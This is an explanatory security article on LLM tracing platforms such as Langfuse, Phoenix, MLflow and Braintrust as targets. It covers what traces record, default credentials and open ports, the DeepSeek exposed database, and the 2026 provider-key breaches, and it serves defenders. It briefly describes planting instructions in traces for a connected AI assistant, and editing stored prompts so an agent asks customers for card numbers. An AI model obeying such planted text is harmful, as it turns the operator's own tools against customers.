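# LLM observability platforms and trace stores as an attack surface

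## What LLM tracing platforms record and where the records are kept

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that reads and writes text. Companies use LLMs to build applications such as support agents, search assistants and coding tools, and their developers usually record every request to find out later what went wrong. The record of one request is called a *trace*. A trace consists of *spans*, and each span records the inputs and outputs of one step, such as a call to the model, a document search or the use of an outside tool. An *observability platform*, such as LangSmith, Langfuse, Braintrust or Arize Phoenix, is software that receives, stores and displays traces. These platforms often include tools for grading answers and editing prompts.

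Tracing platforms keep traces in a *trace store*, a database with file storage beside it. The store is useful to an attacker because it holds, in one searchable place, text that a company otherwise keeps separately in its order system, document archive and mailboxes. The platform often holds working credentials as well. An attacker can get in through any part of the *tracing stack*, which is everything that handles traces, from the code library inside the application to the last exported copy.

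### Why teams record the text itself

Ordinary server software has produced traces for years, but most record little of the data the software handles. A span from a web shop might show that a database query ran, how long it took and whether it failed. An engineer can usually fix a slow query without reading the customer rows it returned. But OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, points out that an engineer usually has to read the prompt and the reply to work out why an LLM gave a bad answer.

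This follows from the way LLM applications fail. The same question can produce different answers on different days, so running it again may not reproduce the fault. Often nothing crashes at all: the server reports success and the answer is wrong. Agents, meaning applications in which the model chooses its own steps and calls tools, add another difficulty, because a mistake in an early step may show only at the end. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds over a simple question. The cause could be a slow model, a slow tool or a loop of retries, and only a record of each step can settle it. (OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting such records from running software, and many LLM platforms accept its format.)

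The structure of LLM traces also makes sensitive details hard to isolate. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) notes that prompts and replies are large blocks of text and that the parameters of tool calls take a different structure every time. In a shop's order table, an administrator can lock the address column or leave it out of a copy. An address in a prompt may be anywhere in a single text field, so column-level controls can't separate it from the rest of the prompt.

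That field can collect data that the people responsible for it don't expect. *The AI Observability Leak*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a security team that found full prompts and responses going to an outside logging service. They included medical summaries, a confidential acquisition memo, and secret keys for the payment service Stripe that support staff had pasted by accident. An engineer had connected the service during a hackathon, and it kept the data for 400 days. The story is second-hand and names no company, but such a leak could happen without any unusual mistake.

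### One trace from a support agent

Suppose an online furniture shop has a support agent. A customer writes that the table in order 48213 arrived with a cracked leg and asks the shop to collect it. The trace of this request might look as follows, with span names in the OpenTelemetry style.

| Span | What it holds | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The customer's message, her user ID and a session ID | The web chat hands the message to the agent, and the application adds the IDs |
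| `chat` (first model call) | The system prompt, which is the shop's standing instructions to the model, including a rule that refunds up to €80 need no human approval | The application puts these instructions in front of every conversation |
| `execute_tool look_up_order` | The order number, then the customer's name, home address, phone number and purchases | The order database returns the whole row, although the agent needed only the purchases |
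| `retrieval` | The search text and a page of the internal returns handbook | The agent searches the shop's documents for the rule on damaged goods |
| `execute_tool book_collection` | The order number, the address and an access token for the courier's system | The library records every argument of the function, and the token is one of them |
| `chat` (last model call) | The system prompt, the conversation, the order data and the handbook page again, then the reply | The application sends the model the full history with each call |

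The customer's address came from the order database, although she never typed it. It now appears in at least three spans because the collection booking and the last model call repeat it. The text of the handbook page is also copied. OpenTelemetry's field for retrieved documents calls for little more than an identifier and a relevance score, but the page's text goes into the next model call, and that call's span records it as input.

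The token enters the trace as a function argument. The developer wrote a function that takes an order number, an address and a token. The model supplies the first two, and the application adds the token just before the call. The token therefore never appears in the conversation, and a developer who checks only the chat transcript for secrets will miss it. To give the function its own span, the developer put a one-line marker above it. According to the documentation of an older version of Langfuse's Python library, that marker captures the function's name and timing, all its arguments, and its return values by default. Langfuse's *Function observe* describes a JavaScript counterpart that can also capture arguments and return values, and that records exceptions automatically.

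Underhill (2026), in *Hack the AI Brain*, reports research by Miggo Security on LangSmith, whose traces can include internal database queries, system prompts, responses from other services and customer records.

Whether a span contains message text depends on the library and its settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that libraries not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, but offer an opt-in. These conventions are still in development, and their new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Several widely used libraries capture content by default. Traceloop's *Prompts, Completions and Embeddings* states that its OpenLLMetry library logs all three by default, and the settings that hide content in Arize AI's OpenInference library are initially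 off.

### The path of a trace

Langfuse is an open-source platform that companies can run themselves. Its architecture is public, so it is a good example for following the furniture shop's trace from the application to the screen. Other platforms differ in their components.

An instrumentation library records each step as a span while the application runs. Langfuse's *Core Concepts*, which calls spans "observations", explains that the library collects them in memory and sends them in batches in the background so that the customer does not have to wait. The library can also send the same trace to several destinations, such as Langfuse and the monitoring service Datadog. Each destination then holds a separate copy of the trace and has its own logins.

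Applications may send spans to the platform through a collector, a relay program that gathers them from many applications. They may also reach model providers through a *gateway*, a proxy that routes requests and often logs them. Because every prompt and reply passes through it, a gateway can produce traces even if the developers never installed a tracing library. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway, and LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1* states that from version 1.81.0 the integration attaches the request and response to a span by default. The gateway of Aptible, a hosting company, can forward the full content of prompts and replies to a customer's Langfuse project. Aptible's documentation warns customers to check first whether that traffic includes regulated data or internal secrets.

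The batch then reaches the platform's ingestion interface, a web address that accepts traces from anyone with a valid *platform key*. The application uses this key to write traces, and in many set-ups the key can also be used to read them. Langfuse's *Encryption* strongly recommends encrypted connections but leaves them to the operator's infrastructure. Usually, a load balancer decrypts the traffic and forwards it unencrypted to the Langfuse server over an internal network.

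The web server then writes the batch straight to blob storage, which is bulk file storage such as Amazon's S3, and puts only a reference to the file into a queue in Redis, a fast in-memory database. A second program, the worker, takes the reference, reads the file and writes its content into ClickHouse, an analytical database built for searching and adding up very large tables. This design prevents traces from being lost when traffic peaks or the database is down. But the address and the courier token now exist both as a raw file and as database rows, so an attacker can get them through either a publicly readable storage bucket or a stolen database password. Images and other attachments go from the client library directly into blob storage.

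Langfuse copies attributes such as the user ID and session ID onto every observation row in ClickHouse. This makes queries fast for the shop's engineers, but would also let an intruder pull out everything about one customer just as easily.

A separate PostgreSQL database holds the data the platform needs to run, which according to Langfuse includes users, projects, platform keys, prompts, test datasets and automatic grading settings. Redis holds the queue and cached copies of the keys and prompts.

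Trace text can leave these stores in several ways. Engineers read it in the web console, and anyone who obtains an engineer's login can read the same pages. A console may not even require a login. For example, the command in OpenTelemetry's walkthrough starts a trace viewer with anonymous access, for local development. Langfuse's *Public API* lists further routes: programmatic queries, manual exports from the console, scheduled exports to cloud storage, and a server that connects AI assistants to the data. Langfuse's *Changelog* records that since June 2026 monitors can also send alerts to Slack, GitHub Actions or any web address the user enters. These alerts report changes in cost, quality or speed, so they normally expose far less than an export does, but the platform has to store a destination and often a credential for each connection.

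### What an attacker can gain

The attacker's most obvious gain is the content of the traces. In the furniture shop, the traces contain addresses and purchases, the handbook, and any credential that passed through a recorded step, such as the courier token. They also contain the system prompt with its €80 rule, from which a fraudster could learn exactly how much to ask for.

Attackers can also gain the platform's stored credentials, the most valuable of which is usually the *provider key*, which a company uses to call and pay for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider. Teams can send traces to a platform without handing over this key, but Langfuse's *LLM Connections* describes two features that need it because the platform itself calls a model: the playground, a page for trying out prompts, and automatic evaluation, in which one model grades another's answers. The credentials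 can belong to one project or, since October 2026, to a whole organisation, in which case every project inherits them.

Langfuse hashes platform keys, storing a scrambled form that can be used to check a key but not to recover it. It has to send provider keys to the provider in their original form, so it encrypts them instead, along with the credentials of integrations, using an encryption key that the operator sets. Someone who steals a copy of the PostgreSQL database gets only the encrypted form, but someone who takes over the running server can probably get the encryption key as well, since the server needs it to operate. Langfuse does not list trace text among the data that gets this extra encryption, and recommends encrypting the database as a whole to protect it. That helps against a stolen disk but not against a person with a valid database login. The courier token in the shop's trace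 therefore has weaker protection than the shop's OpenAI key, although both are working credentials.

Operators can avoid some of this storage. On enterprise plans, Langfuse can call models by assuming a role in the customer's Amazon account, in which case it keeps no Amazon credentials. But in 2026 platforms have generally moved towards holding more keys. In November Langfuse's *Changelog* announced a gateway, still in beta, through which applications call their models with gateway keys while Langfuse keeps the provider keys. LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, has a similar gateway in beta, which sends requests to the providers a team has configured and records every call as a trace. The argument for gateways is sound, since without one each application carries its own copy of a provider key. But a gateway also makes the platform a more valuable target and puts it in the path of live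 requests.

An attacker may also gain control over what the live application does. Many teams keep their prompts in the observability platform so that a product manager can change the wording without a new software release. The application fetches the prompt from Langfuse on first use, keeps a local copy and checks for a newer version in the background. If the furniture shop works this way, an intruder with permission to edit prompts could raise the refund limit or tell the agent to ask customers for their card numbers, without touching the shop's own servers. The agent would follow the new text once its copy refreshed. Each model connection also has a *base URL*, the address to which the platform sends its model requests, and an intruder who changes it can send prompts and keys elsewhere.

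A single platform key can give more than one of these kinds of access. The Langfuse interface for a project lets programs create, read, change and delete traces, evaluations, prompts and configuration, and a project's key can also manage its model connections. An application that only writes traces needs almost none of this access. On 16 October 2026, nine days after adding expiry dates, Langfuse introduced a choice of permissions for new project keys, but its help page on Langfuse keys still includes the instruction to keep "Full access" when creating one. BrowserStack's *API Keys* describes a cleaner split for a rival product, with one key pair that can read and write everything and a separate key that can only send traces. If the furniture shop's key has full access and leaks from a configuration file, whoever finds it can read the addresses and rewrite the agent's instructions without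 exploiting any flaw in the software.

### Self-hosted, hosted and mixed deployment

Who can access these records depends partly on where the platform runs. A company can host it on its own infrastructure, use the vendor's hosted service, or split the data between the two.

| Deployment | Who runs it | Who installs fixes | Who can read trace text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted | The company, on its own or rented servers | The company, after the vendor publishes a release | The company's users and administrators, and any outside model that grades the traces |
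| Hosted service | The vendor | The vendor for the platform; the company for the library in its application | The company's users, plus vendor staff and suppliers with access to the production systems |
| Mixed | Each side runs its own part | Each side for its own part | Depends on which fields go where |

Self-hosting keeps the trace store inside the company's network. The company then becomes responsible for storage, backups, deletion, access control and the consequences of a breach, according to tianpan.co. Langfuse offers a quick single-machine installation for local use and testing, without backups, and larger installations for production. Self-hosters most easily fall behind on patching. Langfuse says its hosted version always runs the latest code and can be ahead of the newest self-hosted release, whereas a company that runs its own copy stays on the old code until someone upgrades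 it. Underhill advises companies with their own LangSmith installations to install the fix for the flaw that Miggo Security found.

A hosted service comes with a security team. Langfuse's *Vulnerability Management* describes automated code scanning, penetration tests by outside experts and a programme for researchers who report flaws. But the customer's traces share a system with those of other *tenants*, customers who have separate areas on the same platform, and a break-in at the vendor can reach many companies at once. The vendor also has suppliers. Langfuse runs a separate Amazon account for each data region, and a September 2026 version of its architecture page also listed ClickHouse Cloud for the trace database, and Datadog and Sentry for monitoring the service. To find out who could read its traces, a customer also has to ask what each of these companies receives.

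Mixed deployments aim to keep sensitive text on systems the company runs. In the version tianpan.co describes, the hosted platform receives only metadata such as model names, timings and costs, while redacted prompts and replies go to a platform that the company runs. For production systems with sensitive data or very large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends that the application store the content elsewhere, under separate access rules, and put only a reference to it in the span. If the furniture shop had done this, an intruder in the hosted console would see that the agent booked a collection and how long the call took, but would need a second set of permissions to read the address.

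A self-hosted platform can still send trace text outside the company's network. When automatic evaluation is on, the platform sends the text to a grading model, and the text leaves the network if an outside provider runs that model. Langfuse lets operators prevent this by running the model inside the same private network.

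## DeepSeek's open log database and self-hosted trace stores without a login

The simplest way to get recorded prompts is to find a database that doesn't require a password. In January 2025, security researchers found one at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It held DeepSeek's general server logs and was not an observability platform, but several tracing platforms store their traces in the same database software, and others require no login by default.

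### How Wiz found the database

Wiz, a cloud security company, began by listing the deepseek.com subdomains reachable from the internet. It found about 30. Most looked harmless and served the chatbot, a status page and the API documentation.

The researchers then checked which ports, the numbered entry points on a server, were open on those hosts. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but two hosts, `oauth2callback.deepseek.com` and `dev.deepseek.com`, also accepted connections on 8123 and 9000. These are the usual ports of ClickHouse, the database that Langfuse uses for traces. Port 8123 takes queries as ordinary web requests, so a browser can send them.

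ClickHouse has a built-in web page at the path `/play` where users can run queries. DeepSeek's page worked without a password. The researchers listed the database's tables with the command `SHOW TABLES` and noticed one called `log_stream`. Wiz told Fortune (2025) and other outlets that it had found the database within minutes of starting its search.

The table had more than a million entries, going back to 6 January 2025. One column held the unencrypted log text, which included chat histories, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Another recorded where each log request came from, and also contained chats, keys and the directory structure of the servers. A column called `span_name` referred to internal API endpoints. The name suggests at least some entries came from tracing code, although DeepSeek was using the table as a general log.

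Wiz reports that its researchers ran no intrusive queries beyond this listing. For example, they didn't try the ClickHouse function that reads files from the server's disk. Wiz warned that an attacker might use it to take passwords and internal documents, depending on DeepSeek's configuration, but that risk remains unproven.

After Wiz told DeepSeek about the database, DeepSeek secured it within hours, according to CyberScoop. Wiz published its account on 29 January but did not say how many people were affected. A million log lines may represent far fewer conversations, because one request usually produces several lines. It is unclear whether anyone else found the database before Wiz did. InfoQ (2025) notes that the search by Wiz's researcher Gal Nagli was straightforward, so others could have repeated it.

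A tester who only prompted the chatbot to reveal secrets or break its rules would have missed the database. DeepSeek's services wrote logs to the database, and nothing in Wiz's account suggests that the model could read them. The million log lines would have been exposed even if the chatbot had refused every malicious prompt. To find them, a tester needed permission to look at DeepSeek's other host names, and at ports that websites don't use.

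### What an intruder can do with write access

Wiz described the access as full control over database operations, which includes changing and deleting data. This is worse than read-only access because an intruder could delete the entries that would show what happened, and the company might then be unable to work out whose data was taken. The intruder could also wipe the table and demand money for a copy.

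False records in a trace store can also do damage. Engineers use traces to decide what to fix, and they copy examples from traces into the datasets they use to test new versions. An intruder could insert traces that make a failing agent look healthy, or put wrong answers into the tests. If the team has connected an AI assistant to its traces, a planted trace could contain instructions for that assistant.

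MLflow, an open-source tool that records machine-learning experiments and stores LLM traces, let strangers write traces to a server even when its operator had turned on the login. The server required a login at the gateway's addresses but not at some others, including the one that receives traces. OSV's *GHSA-75cm-x2w3-8mgf* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the flaw in version 3.9.0 and earlier. It rates the possible harm to data integrity as high and to confidentiality as low.

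### Tracing platforms that use ClickHouse

DeepSeek's mistake would expose a Langfuse trace store in much the same way. Langfuse connects to ClickHouse on port 8123, or 8443 for encrypted connections, and its database account needs permission to read, insert, alter and delete. Anyone who obtains that account's password gets the kind of control that visitors to DeepSeek's database had without a password. LangWatch, another tracing platform, also bundles ClickHouse with its self-hosted version.

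Operators of these platforms would have to remove some protection to be as exposed as DeepSeek was. Langfuse requires a ClickHouse password, and its standard single-machine installation makes the database reachable only from that machine. Langfuse also tells self-hosters never to expose ClickHouse, PostgreSQL, Redis or blob storage to the public internet. The risk is greater in larger installations, where ClickHouse runs on its own server and someone has to write the firewall rules.

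Arize Phoenix stores traces in SQLite or PostgreSQL instead of ClickHouse, according to Langfuse's guide for customers switching from Phoenix. MLflow uses SQLite by default. SQLite is a file on disk with no network port, so a port scan can't find it. On these platforms, an outsider would normally come in through the platform's own web address, and what they can do there depends on how the operator started the platform.

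### Default settings in Langfuse, Phoenix and MLflow

The table shows the state of a new installation if the operator follows the vendor's instructions and changes nothing else. Docker Compose starts several programs from one settings file, and a Helm chart is a ready-made package for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines.

| Installation | Login needed at first start | Example credentials | Where it listens |
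|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse with Docker Compose | Yes, but anyone who reaches the page can sign up | Sample secrets in the settings file; the current guide replaces them with random ones | Ports 3000 (web), 9090 (file storage) and 3031 (gateway) on all network interfaces; databases on the machine itself only |
| Phoenix started directly | No | `admin@localhost` with password `admin`, once login is on | Port 6006 |
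| Phoenix with its Helm chart | Yes | First administrator password `admin` | Depends on the cluster |
| MLflow started with `mlflow server` | No | `admin` with password `password1234`, once login is on | Port 5000, on the machine itself only |

Phoenix is the most open of the three. Its maker, Arize, says authentication is off by default because people may be trying the software for the first time or running it inside a private network. A self-hosted Phoenix accepts traces without a key, according to LiteLLM's *Arize Phoenix*. Each Phoenix instance has only one tenant, so a visitor to an instance without a login can read every project's traces.

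When a team turns on login for an existing Phoenix server, Phoenix stops collecting traces and blocks all API access until someone creates keys and adds them to the applications. Arize recommends scheduling downtime for the change. A team that began with a quick trial therefore has a reason to put it off. The Helm chart avoids this problem by having login on from the start, as the settings in Glama's *phoenix-helm* show. Its first administrator password is still `admin` unless the operator sets another. Phoenix asks for a new password when the administrator first logs in, but if the server is already public, a stranger may log in first.

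MLflow has no login either, but by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. This protects it until an application on another machine needs to send traces and the operator restarts the server with `--host 0.0.0.0`, which opens it on all network interfaces. According to MLflow, this option is typically required in Docker and Kubernetes, and the server's start-up message also mentions it.

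Since version 3.5.0, MLflow has also checked the host name in each request. This stops a malicious website from using a visitor's browser to reach an internal MLflow server. The check doesn't authenticate users, so an attacker who connects directly can pass it by putting the expected host name in the request. MLflow recommends adding authentication through a separate proxy or a private network.

MLflow's own login is a weaker choice. To use it, the operator has to install an extra package and start the server with another option. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* gives the built-in administrator's password as `password1234` and recommends changing it as soon as possible. The login page doesn't limit failed attempts, and every user can read everything unless the operator changes the default permission. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), a public vulnerability entry from February,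 rates the built-in password's severity at 7.3 out of 10.

Langfuse is stricter about logins. Langfuse's *Docker Compose* states that there is no built-in account or password, and that the first user creates one through the sign-up page. But the page stays open afterwards by default, so anyone who can reach it can register with an email address and password. Operators can close it with `AUTH_DISABLE_SIGNUP`.

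Open sign-up is less serious than a missing login. Langfuse keeps projects inside organisations, so a stranger who registers should see none of the company's traces unless the operator automatically adds new users to an existing organisation. But the stranger now has an account, which removes one obstacle to exploiting flaws that require a login. They can also create a project and try features that make the server contact other addresses.

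The sample secrets are a bigger problem. Langfuse's public settings file contains working example values, each marked `# CHANGEME`. In an earlier version of its guide, Langfuse asked users to replace them by hand. The current version includes a short script that writes a random value for each. One of the example values is the administrator password for the file storage on port 9090, which holds the raw trace files. If an operator hasn't replaced it and the port is reachable, anyone who looks up the password can download the traces, even if the console has a proper login.

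Another example value is the key used to encrypt stored provider keys, and that encryption is useless if the key appears in a public file.

Docker adds to the risk by opening a published port on all of the machine's network interfaces unless the operator names an address (Xu, Li and colleagues, *Ollama in the Wild*, 2026). Langfuse warns that firewalls such as ufw, which is common on Ubuntu servers, do not filter ports that Docker publishes. An operator can therefore close port 9090 in ufw, see it listed as closed, and still have it open to the internet. The operator has to block the port in the cloud provider's network rules or in the Docker settings instead.

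Vendors can reply that none of these defaults exposes anything on its own. MLflow listens only locally, Phoenix in this form is meant for private networks, and Langfuse describes its Docker Compose version as suitable for local use and a single test machine. LeakIX, a company that searches the internet for exposed systems, rejects this defence in *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026). It argues that people copy example passwords because that is how one follows a tutorial, and that shipping software open to the world is a design choice. MLflow's Docker Compose instructions fit this description, since they tell the user to copy `.env.dev.example` and start the server, with no editing step in between.

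LeakIX has the better argument, since the step that exposes the server is usually necessary for the software to be useful. A trace store has to accept data from applications, which often run on other machines. Langfuse's new script also shows that a vendor can remove shared passwords without making installation harder.

But better defaults mostly help new installations. Langfuse notes that a machine first started with the example secrets keeps its old passwords when the new script runs, and its fix deletes all stored data. Self-hosters of AI software also seem to update rarely. Xu and colleagues tracked five known flaws in servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version later showed a fixed one.

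### Internet-wide counts of exposed AI tools

Several teams counted self-hosted AI tools on the public internet in 2025 and 2026. Their numbers are easy to misread because a reachable server may still require a password. Where the studies allow it, the table distinguishes servers that are only reachable from those that can be used without a password.

| Study | Tool | Reachable | Answered without a login |
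|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | Ollama | 155,423 | 309 of 384 tested (80%) |
| Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | Open WebUI | 37,242 | 2 of 381 tested (0.5%) |
| Xu and colleagues, 13 February 2026 | Ollama | Not counted separately | 16,059 |
| Marr | Ollama | More than 5,200 | 1,652 |
| Marr | Open WebUI | More than 12,000 | 24 |
| Marr | Flowise | More than 2,650 | 92 |
| Marr | Langflow | More than 300 | 25 |

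Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, a commercial index of internet-connected systems, for 15 tools and found 320,102 services. They then sent requests without credentials to a random sample of each tool's services. Xu and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 address range themselves on Ollama's default port every day for a year and counted the addresses that gave a valid reply.

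In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr searched public web certificate records for host names beginning with terms such as "ai" or "llm", which led to about a million services. This method misses any server with an unrelated name. Marr works for Intruder, a security company that sells this kind of scanning.

Counts of exposed Ollama servers differ so much that the counting method must explain a large part of the gap. Hou and colleagues counted 155,423 servers in the FOFA index on 20 April 2025. Five days later, Xu and colleagues' direct scan reached its highest daily count of the year, 16,821. An index can keep listing a server after it has gone offline, and many Ollama servers are short-lived. In the year-long scan, 26.4% of the addresses appeared on only one day. Over the whole year, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses, more than nine times as many as were active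 on the last day. A figure of 150,000 exposed servers could therefore be a cumulative count of short-lived installations over a year.

An index can also count one machine many times. In Hou and colleagues' data, 6,206 services under a single domain name came from two IP addresses.

The share of servers that answer without a login also depends on the test. Hou and colleagues' 80% for Ollama counts servers that replied to any of a range of requests. Text generation worked on 57% of the servers in the sample. Marr sent "Hello" to servers that listed a model, and 31% replied. Cisco used the search engine Shodan to find over 1,100 Ollama servers and reported that about 20% had models open to unauthorised use.

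None of these Ollama figures measures exposed records, because Ollama doesn't store messages, as Marr points out. A stranger who finds an open server can use its computing power, and sometimes a paid model behind it, but can't read other people's past prompts there. Open WebUI, a chat interface, is closer to a trace store because it keeps conversations. Tens of thousands of its installations are reachable, but in both studies at most about one in 200 answered without a login. A tool's default settings seem to affect exposure far more than the number of copies online does.

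There appears to be no sound public count of open trace stores. The 15 tools in Hou and colleagues' study don't include Langfuse, Phoenix or MLflow, and Marr gives no figures for them. LeakIX reports finding MLflow servers that leak entire training pipelines, but doesn't say how many. Applying Ollama's 80% or Open WebUI's 0.5% to tracing platforms would be guesswork, since Phoenix starts without a login and Langfuse requires one.

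A scanner could count open and protected Phoenix servers without reading any traces. Each server has a page at `/auth.md` that describes how to log in, and if authentication is off, the page states that all endpoints are public. Langfuse servers would be harder to classify, because a scanner that finds a login page would record the server as protected even if sign-up is open or the file storage on port 9090 still has the example password.

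## The Braintrust breach of May 2026 and the provider keys customers had stored

A company that uses a hosted tracing platform leaves firewall rules and default passwords to the vendor, so its traces and keys are only as safe as the vendor's systems. In May 2026 an intruder got into the systems of one such vendor, Braintrust, and probably reached the provider keys its customers had stored there.

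### What Braintrust disclosed

Braintrust learned from a report of suspicious behaviour on 4 May that someone had gained access to one of its Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the company immediately locked the account down, restricted access to related systems and replaced its own internal secrets.

On Tuesday 5 May, Braintrust emailed customers instructions for replacing keys and a list of indicators of compromise, which are details such as network addresses that help others recognise the same attacker. Secure Blink reports that the company also posted a notice on its public trust portal the same day.

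Accounts differ on who received the email. Secure Blink writes that it went to every customer. But Braintrust said in its notice that it had informed the administrators of organisations with stored provider keys (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). It advised all customers to replace any organisation-level provider keys that they used with the platform.

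The known harm is small. Braintrust confirmed that the incident had affected one customer, and three others had reported suspicious spikes in their model usage. The company was still investigating whether those spikes came from stolen keys. The true number of affected customers could be higher, because a thief who used a key sparingly would cause no spike, and calls made with a stolen key look much like the customer's own.

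Braintrust did not say at the time how the intruder got in. It appears to have published no findings since on the cause, the length of the intrusion or the final number of customers affected. It also does not appear to have disclosed whether the intruder reached any traces. Its public statements are about keys, so customers can't conclude from them that the traces were safe.

### Why the platform held provider keys

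Like Langfuse, Braintrust needs a provider key for the features that call a model themselves. Its documentation lists these as playgrounds, scorers for automatic evaluation, the gateway, and experiments, which run a prompt against a set of test cases.

Suppose the furniture shop wants a model to grade every support conversation for accuracy. Some conversations take place at night, when no engineer is there to enter a key, so the platform has to store a key it can use unattended.

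An organisation-level key is the default for every project in a company's Braintrust account, so team members don't each need their own. This helps security because an administrator can replace the key in one place instead of finding copies on many laptops. But a key that serves every team usually needs broad permissions and a high spending limit, which make it more useful to a thief.

Encryption at rest doesn't solve this problem, because the platform's servers, like Langfuse's, have to decrypt a key before they can call the provider with it. In a typical cloud set-up, they do this through a key management service in the same cloud account, which decrypts the key for any program with the right permissions. An intruder who controls the account can decrypt the keys without breaking the encryption, by granting themselves those permissions or taking over a server that already has them.

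Braintrust has not said how much control its intruder had, but it considered the keys likely exposed. Northflank, which hosts other companies' applications, gave a blunter warning after its own breach in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes its status page: "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted." Environment variables are settings that a program reads as it runs, and developers often keep provider keys in them.

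A platform can avoid the problem by not storing long-lived keys. Braintrust now offers this for organisation-level connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry, if the customer uses its hosted service with the gateway turned on. For each request, Braintrust signs a short-lived token that identifies it and exchanges that token for temporary access at the provider. An intruder inside Braintrust's systems might still obtain temporary access, but it would expire soon after Braintrust shut the intruder out, whereas a stolen API key usually works until someone revokes it.

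### "Security incident" or "breach"

In its notice, Braintrust acknowledged unauthorised access to an AWS account and called it a security incident. Its spokesperson Martin Bergman told TechCrunch there was "no evidence of a breach at this time", according to Secure Blink. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security, who had received Braintrust's notification, told SecurityWeek that every evaluation, observability and gateway tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse", and that attackers now treat these warehouses as top targets.

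Bergman may have used "breach" narrowly, to mean something like confirmed theft of customer data. In the ordinary sense, an outsider who gets into an account that holds customers' keys has breached it. Braintrust's email to customers also mentioned one confirmed affected customer, which is hard to reconcile with "no evidence".

The intruder may not have taken every stored key. Blasco estimated whose keys were at risk, naming Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion, Ramp and Stripe among the companies whose keys Braintrust had likely stored. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone misused them.

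### Other stores of provider keys attacked in 2026

A breach later in the year fits Blasco's wider claim. In October, attackers broke into an older system at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) explains that some users store provider keys in OpenCode Console, the company's online platform. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, warned that keys for all three providers might be exposed.

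A week later an intruder attacked Comet, whose Opik platform does much the same job as Braintrust. According to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026), the intruder started with an API key from an inactive user account without administrator rights. They then took 29 of Comet's own provider keys, apparently by changing the address to which Opik sent them. Comet learned of the attack from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. Comet says the intruder did not reach customers' data or keys.

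| Company | Date in 2026 | Keys at risk | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braintrust | 4 May | Customers' organisation-level provider keys | One customer affected; three more reported usage spikes |
| OpenCode | 17 October | Provider keys that users kept in Console | 1.4% of Console users affected; developers reported unauthorised charges |
| Comet | 24–26 October | Comet's own OpenAI and Anthropic keys | The intruder took 29 keys |
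| Northflank | 30 October | Customers' environment variables, including provider keys | Users reported unauthorised use of their keys; Northflank gave no number |

Of the affected companies, only Braintrust and Comet run observability platforms, but provider keys are valuable to thieves wherever they are stored. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been collecting AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running models at someone else's expense. OpenCode linked its breach to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on large numbers of outputs from an existing one. Sceptics replied that it was a straightforward breach and that nobody had shown what the keys were used for.

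A store of many customers' keys attracts attackers because one break-in can open many accounts. Other developer tools had this weakness before LLM platforms did. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal system at CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software for other companies, and CircleCI told its customers to replace "any and all secrets" they had stored there.

After such a break-in, the vendor can't finish the clean-up alone. Braintrust could lock its AWS account, but a copied OpenAI key works from any computer until the customer or OpenAI cancels it.

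### How a customer should respond

Customers should first list every provider key the platform may have held. Braintrust's advice was about organisation-level keys, but projects can also have their own keys, which are listed on the same settings page.

Traces may also contain keys. Versions 0.4.0 to 3.23.0 of Braintrust's JavaScript library could record an API key in a trace if the developer passed it directly to the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. Braintrust provides a query that finds the affected traces without displaying the keys. Its changelog describes the release with the fix only as a clean-up "to reduce trace noise", so a customer who relied on the changelog would not have known to replace any keys.

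The next step is to replace the keys and revoke the old ones. According to SecurityWeek's summary, Braintrust told customers to open the settings page, delete or revoke the existing secrets, enter new ones and check the timestamps. But deleting a key there removes only Braintrust's copy. The key remains valid until the customer revokes it with the provider that issued it, such as OpenAI. Northflank gave clearer instructions, telling customers to revoke credentials with the provider and then generate replacements.

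If there is no sign of misuse, a customer can install the new key before revoking the old one, so that requests don't fail for lack of a key. The customer also has to update any other application that used the old key. But if the provider's logs show strange calls, it is better to revoke the old key at once and accept an outage.

In May 2026, LiteLLM, the gateway project, accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. It noticed and took the file down but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into LiteLLM's tools, gained control of its code repositories and released a version of LiteLLM that stole users' credentials. Within about four and a half hours of uploading that version, the attacker was trying stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they could use, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed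 hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). A customer who waits a few days to revoke a stolen key may therefore be too late.

The customer should then confirm the change. Braintrust shows when someone last changed each key and who did it, as the company promised after the breach. Renaming a connection doesn't alter that date. A recent timestamp proves that Braintrust holds a new key, but not that the old one has stopped working. To check that, the customer can send the provider a request with the old key and make sure the provider rejects it.

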